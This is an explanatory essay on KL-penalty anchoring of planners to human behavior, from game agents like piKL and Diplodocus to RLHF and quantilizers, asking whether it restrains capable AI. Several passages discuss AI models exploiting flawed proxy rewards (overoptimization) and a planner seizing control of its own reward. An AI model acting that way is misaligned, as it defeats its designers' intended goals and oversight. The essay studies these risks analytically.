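# Whether anchoring superhuman planners to human behavior transfers from games to open-world AI

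## What it means to anchor a planner to human behavior

A planner is a system that chooses actions by estimating their consequences. It may search ahead when it chooses, learn from rewards beforehand (reinforcement learning), or do both. Anchoring a planner to human behavior means subtracting a penalty from its score that grows as its choices move away from a fixed model of what people do. Anchored planners have played chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy both well and in a recognizably human way, and developers train language models with nearly the same formula. Much of the interest in the technique comes from the hope that such a penalty would make very capable systems safer outside games, by keeping their actions within the range of things a person might do.

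In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers. They all give orders simultaneously, and doing well depends heavily on coordinating with rivals. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can settle on conventions that no human shares. Researchers at Meta AI therefore built programs that search for strong orders, with a penalty for those that human players seldom give. They did this first with an algorithm called piKL and then in an agent called Diplodocus.

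A language model can work as an agent, writing code or managing accounts. Its developers reward it when a checker, or a learned model of human approval, scores its work highly. They subtract a penalty when its output becomes improbable under a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same system. If the agent plans better than anyone who supervises it and the scoring has a flaw, would the kind of penalty that kept the Diplomacy program playing like a person also keep this agent from exploiting the flaw?

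### The anchored objective

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies in this sense, but nobody can write them down. The trusted policy, *h*, is the behavior of the actual people whom a designer wants a planner to stay near. The planner needs a stand-in for *h* that it can compute, and researchers usually build one by imitation learning, also called behavior cloning. They take records of what people did in various situations and train a neural network to give those actions high probability in those situations. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network as its anchor policy, τ, the fixed policy toward which it biases a planner. τ is an estimate of *h* that can be good in common situations and poor in rare ones.

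The penalty needs a measure of how far the planner's policy, π, lies from τ. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

The divergence is the average, over actions drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of how much more probable π makes each action than τ does. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two policies agree. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets it as the evidence an observer can expect to collect, while watching π act, that π and not τ is choosing the actions. If π makes an action certain and τ gives it a probability of 1%, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

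An anchored planner then maximizes

expected reward − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where λ is the anchor strength. A high λ keeps the planner near the anchor and a low λ lets it pursue reward. For a single decision, with Q(a) standing for the estimated value of action a, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of KL into the objective and collecting the logarithms gives λ·ln Z minus λ times the divergence of π from the policy just given. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals that policy, so that policy maximizes the objective.

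Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the anchor is the prior, exp(Q/λ) serves as the evidence, and the planner's policy is the posterior. An action that the anchor gives zero probability therefore stays at zero whatever its value, and every other action keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the second point as a guarantee against collapse onto a single action. The total drift from the anchor is also limited, because the planner could always play τ with no penalty, so its penalty never exceeds the reward it gains by deviating. Jacob and colleagues prove a version of this for their Diplomacy algorithm, showing that in the long run the divergence is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the possible rewards.

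### Three orders and one value of λ

An invented Diplomacy turn illustrates the formula. The player can hold a border, support a neighbor's attack, or convoy an army to an unlikely coast. The anchor, trained on human games, gives these orders probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The planner estimates their values at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60, so it ranks the convoy first even though people almost never play it.

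| Anchor strength λ | Hold | Support | Convoy | KL(π‖τ), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 27% | 3% | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 63% | 8% | 29% | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 2% | 70% | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 4.6 |

At λ = 0.1 the planner plays much like a person, with slightly better judgment. It shifts some probability from support to hold and tries the convoy about one time in thirty. At λ = 0.01 it almost always plays the convoy. The anchor favors hold over the convoy by 60 to 1, while the value gap of 0.10 favors the convoy by a factor of exp(0.1/λ). The convoy becomes more likely than hold when that factor exceeds 60, which happens when λ falls below 0.1/ln 60, about 0.024.

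The change is abrupt because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out. The effect of λ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every value in the example by ten while leaving λ at 0.1 makes the planner behave as it did at 0.01.

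The formula gives the same result whether or not the estimate of 0.60 is right. If it is right, the planner has found a strong move that people overlook, and a strong anchor keeps the planner from playing it. If the true value is 0.20, the planner has overrated a bad move, and only the anchor keeps the planner from playing it.

### Why the order of the two policies matters

KL(π‖τ) averages over the planner's actions, so it is large when the planner often takes actions that are improbable under the anchor. KL(τ‖π) averages over the anchor's actions and is large when the planner almost never takes actions that are common under the anchor.

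The example could also include a withdrawal so strange that the anchor gives it zero probability. If a planner chooses this withdrawal one time in ten and otherwise follows the anchor, KL(π‖τ) is infinite. KL(τ‖π) is only about 0.1 nats, because it averages over the anchor's choices, which never include the withdrawal. If a planner instead holds 99% of the time and convoys 1%, never choosing the support order that the anchor sometimes chooses, KL(π‖τ) is only 0.5 nats and KL(τ‖π) is infinite.

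The first kind of protection is better for safety. Cohen and colleagues call KL(π‖τ) the "safety-conscious" order because a bad outcome that is impossible under the anchor stays impossible under any policy at a finite divergence from it. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so in practice unlikely actions raise the divergence instead of being ruled out. If the anchor gives an action probability *p*, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of ln(1/*p*) nats. The protection is also relative to τ, which is only a model of the people, *h*. Imitation learning reduces KL(*h*‖τ), which leaves room for τ to give some probability to things that *h* would never do.

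The game results use both orders of the KL divergence. Jacob and colleagues used KL(π‖τ) in Diplomacy. In chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play guided by a prior policy and is approximately equivalent to penalizing KL(τ‖π). They chose KL(π‖τ) for Diplomacy because it made the analysis and programming easier, and they report that the exact form was not critical for their purposes.

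The chess and Go work aimed at strong play and accurate prediction of human moves, though, and the order of the KL divergence does matter for rare actions. With KL(τ‖π) as the penalty, the best policy becomes π(a) = λ·τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where the constant α makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, at λ = 0.1, the convoy gets 18%, compared with 3% under the other order. At λ = 0.01, the convoy gets 91% and hold keeps 6%, whereas hold nearly vanished under the other order. The comparison is rough because equal values of λ are not quite equal strengths across the two orders. The chess and Go results therefore come from the order that protects less against improbable actions.

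Language-model training mostly uses KL(π‖τ), which papers in that field call the reverse KL. The reasons are often practical. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on a small model, reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the model's output more random than the task needed.

### The same objective in language-model training

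In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trains on a reward learned from human judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set the pattern. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model *r* to those choices, and then trained a language model to maximize

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

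Here x is the prompt, y is the model's text, and ρ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term averages to β·KL(π‖ρ) over the texts that π produces, so this is the anchored objective with β in place of λ and ρ in place of τ. The solution is the same as above, with a whole text in place of a single action. When Ziegler and colleagues let the model move further from ρ, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

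Reference models have moved away from plain imitation of human writing, and so further from the practice in games. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used something close to a plain imitation, a version of GPT-2 trained on web text and, for some tasks, on books as well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a reference made by further training GPT-3 on demonstrations, a good part of them written by hired contractors. That model still imitated people, first a very large group writing about everything and then a small group doing one job. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the field as of 2026, the reference is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Such a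 checkpoint is no longer a pure imitation of anybody, since it has already been trained on a reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the reference models of leading systems as purely predictive, which fits the 2019 recipe better than it fits Lambert's account. Some developers of reasoning models leave out the penalty altogether.

The penalty in the code may also differ from the one on paper. Computing the exact divergence over all possible texts is infeasible, so programmers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how they do this. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each sampled token (a word or piece of a word). It works as intended when the programmer subtracts it from the reward. If the programmer puts it in the loss function instead, its gradient averages to zero, so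 it does not systematically pull the model toward the anchor. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, popularized another estimate. Training with that estimate was stable in the paper's experiments, but its gradient is biased and it does not optimize the stated objective.

### A price per step or a budget for the episode

A language model produces text token by token, and a game program plays turn by turn, so the designer has to decide how the divergence adds up. In the common setup, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives the reward at the end of the text and a penalty on each token. The divergence over a whole episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An average of 0.05 nats per step adds up to 2 nats over a game of 40 moves and 500 nats over a task of 10,000 steps.

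A penalty per step discourages divergence from the anchor but doesn't cap the total. If a plan would raise the total reward by 1 and λ is 0.1, the planner gains by diverging up to 10 nats to follow it, which is enough to make certain a course of action that the anchor would follow once in 22,000 tries. If the plan would raise the reward by 5, the limit rises to 50 nats. Cohen and colleagues found this problem when they trained a language model with a constant penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the model learned nothing.

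They turned to a KL budget, a cap on the total divergence over the episode, and built a network that could not exceed it. They tried caps of 10 and 20 nats for conversations of 256 tokens. The cap holds however large the reward grows, which helps if the planner discovers a way to earn an enormous reward. But it does not control how the divergence is distributed over the episode. Twenty nats spread over 200 tokens is a tenth of a nat per token, which a reader would hardly notice. If the planner uses all 20 nats in one turn, it can make certain a reply to which the anchor assigns a probability of about one in 485 million.

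Ziegler and colleagues had used a method between the two. They raised or lowered β during training to keep the average divergence near a target, which was 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations. They did this because training runs with the same β ended up at quite different distances from ρ, which made them hard to compare. This method adjusts the average divergence but doesn't cap the divergence in any single episode.

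### Three jobs for an anchor

Researchers have added this penalty to their objectives for different reasons, and the reasons decide what counts as success.

One purpose of anchoring is to help a planner predict people and coordinate with them. A cooperative game may have countless workable conventions, and humans use only a few of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since a program that learned a game with free conversation purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. For this purpose, resemblance to people is itself the goal. Researchers can measure it by how often a policy's most probable action is the one a person took (human prediction accuracy) and by how well the program plays with people. The paper's own agent modeled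 the other players with a range of anchor strengths but chose its own orders with a low λ, or weak anchor, because the best reply to humanlike players need not itself be very humanlike.

Anchoring can also guide exploration. In a large game, a learner that starts from random behavior may never find a good strategy, and human examples narrow the search. AlphaStar, which reached expert level at StarCraft II, was penalized for departing from a policy trained on human games. Its developers wrote that this was to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". For this purpose, resembling humans matters only if it speeds up training or leads to stronger play.

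Anchoring can cause problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment that kept the imitated policy's average behavior at 60% of the best possible performance while narrowing the spread of its actions. As the spread shrank toward zero, the penalty exploded and learning became unstable. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, describes a milder problem. The anchor steadies training but also confines the search to solutions that are already fairly probable under the reference model.

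An anchor matters for safety because it is meant to restrain the planner. Designers want true utility, but they train the planner on a proxy reward, a score they can compute. Optimizing the proxy too far can lower the true utility, which is called overoptimization. The InstructGPT paper gives preventing this as the reason for its penalty. Ziegler and colleagues likewise wanted to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. Cohen and colleagues ask much more of the anchor. They want it to stop a planner from seizing control of its own reward, even when the planner is capable enough to work out that it could. An anchor that keeps a chatbot's summaries readable has not yet been tested against such a planner.

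The three jobs depend on different parts of the anchor. Suppose that in the Diplomacy turn people actually play the convoy once in 10,000 games, not once in 100 as the anchor estimated. Correcting the anchor would not change its prediction, since hold is still the most probable order, and a learner looking for good strategies would lose little with either anchor. But the value of λ below which the planner prefers the convoy to hold would drop from about 0.024 to about 0.0115. A planner at λ = 0.02 would therefore choose the convoy under the original anchor and hold under the corrected one. Restraint depends on the probabilities the anchor gives to actions that people hardly ever take, and prediction accuracy is least informative about those probabilities.

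On the other hand, the penalty works the same way whatever its designers wanted it for. An anchor that penalizes unusual orders in Diplomacy penalizes all of them, including any that look good only because of a mistake in the value estimate. A planner that stayed close to human play while playing far better than a model that imitates people is also some reason to think that capability and restraint can coexist. So people who agree on every formula above can still disagree about whether an anchor's success in games, at predicting people and guiding exploration, is evidence that it can restrain a planner whose objective is flawed.

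## What the game experiments showed

A network that only imitates people usually plays worse than they do. Another research group trained Maia, a family of chess networks, on games from the website Lichess, using about 10 million games for each band of player ratings. Jacob and colleagues report that the strongest version plays hundreds of rating points below the players it learned from, who were rated 1900 to 1999. In Go, networks trained on professional games have not risen above the middle of the expert range on online servers.

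Programs that learn by self-play, by contrast, can be strong without playing like humans. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, then the top open-source Go program, ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman strength. KataGo's preferred move matched the professional's move 35% to 43% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a network trained to imitate professionals. They wanted to know whether a planner anchored to human behavior could be both strong and humanlike.

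### Chess and Go

For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, with an imitation network as the anchor policy τ. The program starts from the current position and follows one line of play at a time. At each position along the line it chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far for the move, n(a) is the number of times it has tried that move, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and *c* is a constant the programmer sets. The second term is large for moves that people often play and shrinks each time the search tries them, so the search looks at humanlike moves first and shifts to others if they turn out better. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. At the end, the program picks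 one move to play, with each move's probability proportional to its number of tries.

This rule contains no explicit penalty for leaving the anchor. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived the KL(τ‖π) penalty that it implies and found the strength of that penalty to be

λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of legal moves. Once N is large, λ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the anchor loosens as the program thinks for longer. A search a hundred times as long has an anchor about a tenth as strong, unless the programmer raises *c* to compensate. (The main text of the chess and Go paper prints a λ that grows with the length of the search, but its appendix uses the shrinking one.)

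Jacob and colleagues limited the search to 50 visits and varied *c*. Because the search was so short, they left |A| out of the formula, so λ is about *c*/7. The chess columns below come from the strongest Maia, predicting players of the rating it was trained on. The Go columns come from a network that Jacob and colleagues trained on about 73,000 professional games and tested on 6,500 later ones. The win rates are against the same network playing without search, and a draw counts as half a win.

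| *c* | Approximate λ | Chess moves predicted | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Loosening the anchor by lowering *c* improved both playing strength and prediction of human moves until *c* reached 2. Below 2, strength kept rising but prediction got worse, and at *c* = 0.5 the program predicted human moves less well than the network alone. The gains in prediction were small, 1.1 points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but the standard error was only about 0.1.

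Search probably made the program more humanlike because people search too, and a network that picks moves without searching misses that part of how they play. The gains fit this explanation, since they were larger for stronger players and in slower games. Search added 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For the 1900 group, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with fifteen minutes a side and fifteen seconds more per move, although the slow games were few and the 2.2 figure is uncertain by half a point or more. So the improvement at *c* = 2 was more than a good compromise between two goals, because planning was part of the human behavior that the network had failed to copy.

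Winning 88% of games corresponds to a lead of about 350 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. Maia started hundreds of points below the people it was imitating, so the search roughly brought it up to their level. Jacob and colleagues suggest this too, and note that they did not test the program against people. The chess and Go results are therefore about closing a gap below human level, and they provide little evidence about a planner far above it. Accuracy was already falling at the strongest settings they tried.

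### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and share a limited supply of hints. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation network on about 236,000 two-player games. They then added a search that estimates the value of each action by simulating the rest of the game many times. They weighted each action by τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the probability the imitation network gives the action, Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and a larger λ keeps play closer to the imitation network.

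In Hanabi, the network alone predicted 63.6% of human moves, and two copies playing together averaged 8.8 points out of 25. When both players searched at λ = 10, the average rose to 15.2 with no loss of prediction accuracy. (The values of λ are larger than in the other games because Hanabi scores run up to 25.) The network, which served as the anchor, sometimes played bad moves it had learned from human data, including some that end the game with no points. Much of the gain came from the planner correcting these moves.

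Search with no anchor averaged 20.2 points and predicted only 25.3% of human moves. A weak anchor (λ = 0.5) raised these figures to 23.1 points and 56%. The search depends on a second network that predicts the hidden cards, which was trained on games played in the human style. Jacob and colleagues suggest that its predictions get worse as play moves away from that style. They could check this because the hidden cards can also be worked out exactly, with more computation. In a version where only one player searched and both always took their top choice, unanchored search scored 22.8 with predicted cards and 23.5 with exact calculation. Adding a weak anchor to the search with predicted cards raised its score to 23.1.

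The differences are small, but they are the closest these experiments come to testing whether an anchor protects a planner from its own mistakes. The anchor helped by keeping the planner in situations where a learned component was reliable, and a planner without that flawed component did better with no anchor. However, the flaw was in a guess about cards, while the score itself was exact.

### Diplomacy with anchored equilibrium search

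Tree search of this kind does not work in Diplomacy, because everyone moves at once and the best order depends on orders that nobody has revealed. Jacob and colleagues needed a method that worked out all seven players' choices together, and they built piKL-Hedge for this. They used the version of the game without negotiation, in which players can signal only through their orders. (CICERO, Meta's agent for the version with negotiation, came later.)

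Each turn, piKL-Hedge does the following:

1. An imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a complete set of orders, one for each of the player's units.
2. A value network, trained on human games, estimates how well each player will end up after any combination of these actions. The program looks only one turn ahead.
3. The program samples an action for every player from that player's current policy, and works out how each of the player's other candidates would have done against the same opposing actions.
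4. It updates every player's policy to be proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)], where Q(a) is the average value of the action so far and κ is a number that shrinks from round to round.
5. After 512 rounds it averages each player's policies over all the rounds and draws its own orders from its own average.

As κ approaches zero, the expression in step 4 becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution to the anchored objective. Unlike in a single-player problem, Q(a) depends on the other players' policies, which are also changing. Each player therefore responds to the others while under a penalty for leaving the human policy. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Jacob and colleagues prove that the averages approach an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own policy once the penalty is counted. The proof does not cover Diplomacy,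 which has seven players, so the evidence there is experimental.

The program played 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. A player's score is the square of its supply centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. At λ = 0.1, piKL-Hedge predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 21.1%, which the paper reports as a 1.4-times improvement. As the anchor weakened, the score rose to 44.2% at λ = 0.01 and peaked at 52.7% at λ = 0.001, then fell, reaching 46.9% at λ = 0.00001. Two searches with no anchor scored 46.5% and 46.2%, and predicted human orders about 6% less accurately than the version at λ = 0.001.

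So a weak anchor beat no anchor on both measures, but no single value of λ gave both the highest accuracy and the greatest strength. The version that matched the imitation network's accuracy scored less than half as much as unanchored search, and the strongest version was somewhat less accurate. In chess and Go, anchored search had predicted people clearly better than imitation alone, but it did not do so here. Its advantage in strength over unanchored search was also smaller against more varied opponents. In a pool of eight different programs, piKL-Hedge at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and an unanchored search 31.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 on each.

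Two features of the design make it hard to say what the anchor did. First, the same λ applied to all seven players, so changing it altered the program's forecast of its rivals as well as its own choices. The higher score could have come entirely from better forecasts of six humanlike opponents, with no benefit from restraining the program's own orders. Second, the "unanchored" searches also chose among at most 30 actions that the imitation network rated as likely, so they could not play an order that no person would consider unless the network included it by mistake. The experiment therefore compares a candidate list plus a penalty with a candidate list alone.

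### Why starting from human play was not enough

piKL-Hedge searches with networks that stay fixed. A program can usually get stronger by training its networks on its own games, and Meta had already built one that did so in Diplomacy. This program, DORA, learned from scratch by playing copies of itself. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game and played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone but itself.

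Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program, called DNVI, that began self-play from networks that imitate people. Despite this start, it too diverged from human play as training went on, and it ended up much weaker than their anchored agent and much worse at predicting human orders.

The human data determined only where training started. In each round, the policy network learns to copy what the search preferred against copies of the program, and the value network learns what happened when those copies played on. A player might support a neighbor's unit to signal an alliance, for example, but that order is valuable only if the neighbor understands it. If the copies respond a little differently from people, the value network learns that the human signal is worth less, the search uses it less, and the next generation gains even less by responding to it. Nothing in the training pushes the program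 back toward human play. Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, and earlier work had found that two programs trained equally well could each look very weak among copies of the other.

Freezing part of DNVI helped somewhat. One variant updated only its value network during self-play and kept drawing its candidate moves from the human imitation network. Its average score in a pool of assorted programs was 20%, compared with 15% for DNVI and 13% for DORA.

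Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built, keeps the human anchor in every search throughout training. It replaces the single λ with a range, from which it randomly draws a value for each player in each round of the search. This represents uncertainty about whether a player follows custom closely or calculates. Bakhtin and colleagues also justify the range on statistical grounds, since a single λ implies that a player's chance of choosing an action falls off exponentially as the action gets worse, while a mixture allows more variety.

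The two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, are named only for the λ values used in training. Diplodocus-High drew λ from 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low from 0.0001 and 0.1. In actual games, both versions modeled the other players with the same four values, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot to play the best reply to the imitation network. During training, BRBot had no anchor on its own play, and the other six players made the moves the network predicted humans would make. A designer who completely trusted the network to predict people might build such a bot. The researchers give two reasons why Diplodocus should do better. People make very bad moves less often than the network does, and a program trained only against the network learns to exploit its particular mistakes. BRBot could therefore overoptimize against a flawed model of people,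 while the mixture of anchor strengths gave Diplodocus a model that was harder to exploit.

Most of the benefit appears to have come through training. When Bakhtin and colleagues added the new search to networks that had only imitated people, it made little or no difference to the score, but it made a large difference when the networks had learned from anchored self-play. The value network in particular had learned what positions are worth when the players continue sensibly and in a human style. It could also judge positions that need accurate defense, which imitation networks tend to misplay.

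### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues then organized 200 games involving 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The players knew a program was present but not which player it was, because everyone was anonymous. The organizers paid people by the hour, not by result, so that nobody would gain by colluding. Four programs played 50 games each. The table also gives their scores in the pool of assorted programs. The margins are one standard error.

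| Program | Anchor during self-play training | Score with people | Elo rank among 43 regular players | Score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | None on itself; others imitate people | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

In the tournament, the two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games, but the margins of error are wide. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the tournament results don't establish which is stronger. In the games among programs, Diplodocus-High was clearly ahead, by about 10 points. Its 14-point tournament lead over DORA, with a standard error of 5, is much harder to attribute to chance.

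Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group, but they say the results do not prove it better than the best human players. The person ranked second averaged 25% over only 13 games, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. The contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so tournament games earlier than planned.

Three expert players reviewed games by each program without knowing which was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed on which one. Two thought Diplodocus-High was more humanlike. The third preferred Diplodocus-Low and called it "stronger than a human in certain ways while still being very human-like", but another expert rated it very weak. Each expert saw only seven games per program, and no two saw the same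 games, so some of the disagreement may come from the sample.

The experts agreed almost unanimously that DORA picked fights it could not win, attacked too many neighbors at once and failed to allow for their resentment. The method that produced DORA had beaten people in the two-player game, so DORA's failure here is the clearest evidence in the series that planning skill without a human anchor can fail badly among people.

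### How loosely the anchor held Diplodocus

How much an anchor restrains a planner depends on the penalty on the planner's own actions. For its own orders, Diplodocus used λ = 0.01 on the first turn, because Bakhtin and colleagues wanted its openings to be varied and to resemble human ones, and λ = 0.0001 after that. At λ = 0.0001, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score is enough to offset odds of 22,000 to 1 against an order under the anchor. At λ = 0.1, offsetting the same odds would take an advantage of 100 percentage points, the difference between winning outright and getting nothing.

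Diplodocus was strongly anchored to human behavior mainly in its model of the other players, and only weakly in its own choices. This was deliberate, because the other players do not know that their opponent is so weakly anchored. Anyone who copied this design for a language-model agent would anchor the agent's forecasts of people and leave its own choices almost unanchored.

Human play still influenced those choices indirectly. Diplodocus picked from up to 30 candidate actions proposed by a network trained on searches across the whole range of λ, including the most humanlike settings. Its value estimates were also based on play continuing in a human style. These influences may have prevented odd moves more effectively than the penalty did, but nobody measured their separate effects on Diplodocus's own orders.

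The evidence that Diplodocus is humanlike needs careful reading for the same reason. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Diplodocus-High continued to predict human orders with high accuracy during training. They measured this on its policy network without search, and that network had learned to predict a player with a randomly drawn λ. In the tournament, Diplodocus chose its moves by running search on top of the network, with λ = 0.0001. The evidence that these moves resembled human play is the opinion of the three experts.

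### Rare moves and the missing measure of harm

The chess and Go programs did apply the anchor to their own moves, at a strength where they still predicted people well. But their penalty was KL(τ‖π), which is less protective than KL(π‖τ). An example shows the size of the difference. The anchor gives one move a low probability *p*, but that move looks better than all the others, which are equally good. Under KL(π‖τ), the planner plays that move half the time once its advantage reaches λ · ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). Under KL(τ‖π), the required advantage is 2λ · (1 − 2*p*), by the formula of Grill and colleagues.

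For a move that people play once in a million games, the advantage needed is about 14λ under KL(π‖τ) and 2λ under KL(τ‖π). For rarer moves, the first figure keeps growing while the second stays at 2λ. An anchor of the kind used in the chess and Go experiments therefore requires a fixed advantage for even the least human move. The short searches partly hid this. With 50 visits, the program may never try a move that the anchor considers very unlikely, and so never find that it looks good. A longer search will eventually try such a move, and λ will be smaller by then.

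None of the measures in these experiments would have shown such a problem. Prediction accuracy depends only on the move rated most probable. Jacob and colleagues also report cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln π(a) over the moves people played and is lower for a better forecast. In chess, search with *c* = 2 lowered it from 1.440 to 1.418, so the whole distribution became more humanlike, not just the top choice. Yet a program could shift 1% of its probability from ordinary moves to moves that nobody has ever played and raise its cross-entropy by only 0.01, less than half of the improvement from search. It would make at least one such move in about a third of 40-move games.

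In a board game, this would lose the player a few points at worst. The researchers measured how well the programs played and how closely their play resembled that of people. They had no reason to count harmful actions, since the rules allow none that matter outside the game and the planners were optimizing the same score their designers cared about. A test of restraint would need a planner that can score higher by doing something its designers do not want, and a count of how often it does so at each anchor strength.

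## The case that anchoring carries over

The argument for transfer starts from the anchoring formula more than from the games. An anchored planner needs a set of possible actions, a reference distribution over them and a score, none of which has to come from the rules of a game. On this view, the games showed that the formula can produce strong, humanlike play, while the reasons to trust it elsewhere are some general mathematics and trials outside board games.

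### The anchor as part of the goal

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is part of the goal, rather than a patch on a planner whose real goal is reward. Without the penalty, the best policy for a language model is to answer a given prompt with the highest-scoring text every time. They call this distribution collapse. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the model would give the same poem to everyone who asked for a poem. Nobody wants such a model, so expected reward alone does not fully describe what developers want.

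With the penalty, the target is a whole distribution, the posterior of the Bayesian reading, rather than a single best text. Korbak and colleagues support this reading with two observations. Training on reward alone, in tasks from translation to writing code, made models' output less fluent and more repetitive. Generative distributional control, which also fits a model to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to penalized training. They conclude that the benefit comes from fitting the distribution.

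This reading also lets designers choose the target. If a chatbot must never curse, they can start from the anchor, set the probability of every text that contains cursing to zero, and keep all other texts in their original proportions. They can then ask separately whether the target is right and whether training has come close to it.

The anchor is attractive for safety because it is part of the planner's objective and no longer looks like a penalty that a clever planner would try to avoid. An action that people almost never take starts with a very low probability of being chosen.

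But the two descriptions refer to the same objective, so they recommend the same behavior, and a planner that is dangerous under one description is still dangerous under the other. The Bayesian reading also treats the reward as equally reliable evidence everywhere. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can learn to exploit its errors. They add that their view so far gives little guidance on settings such as the anchor strength, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the result for safety. They were mostly concerned with keeping text fluent and varied, which a much weaker anchor can do.

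### A bound that holds for any cost

A stronger argument comes from a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a system told to make money on the stock market. If its score leaves out everything except money, a plan that crashes the market can look excellent. Taylor suggested replacing the maximizer with a quantilizer, which works as follows:

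1. Take a trusted distribution of actions, for example the things a person might do, weighted by how likely a person is to do them.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

When *q* = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates people. As *q* shrinks toward zero, it gets closer to always choosing the best action a person could conceivably take.

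A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 discards nine tenths of the probability and multiplies the rest by ten, so it never makes any action more than ten times as likely as it was. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) · expected cost of the trusted distribution

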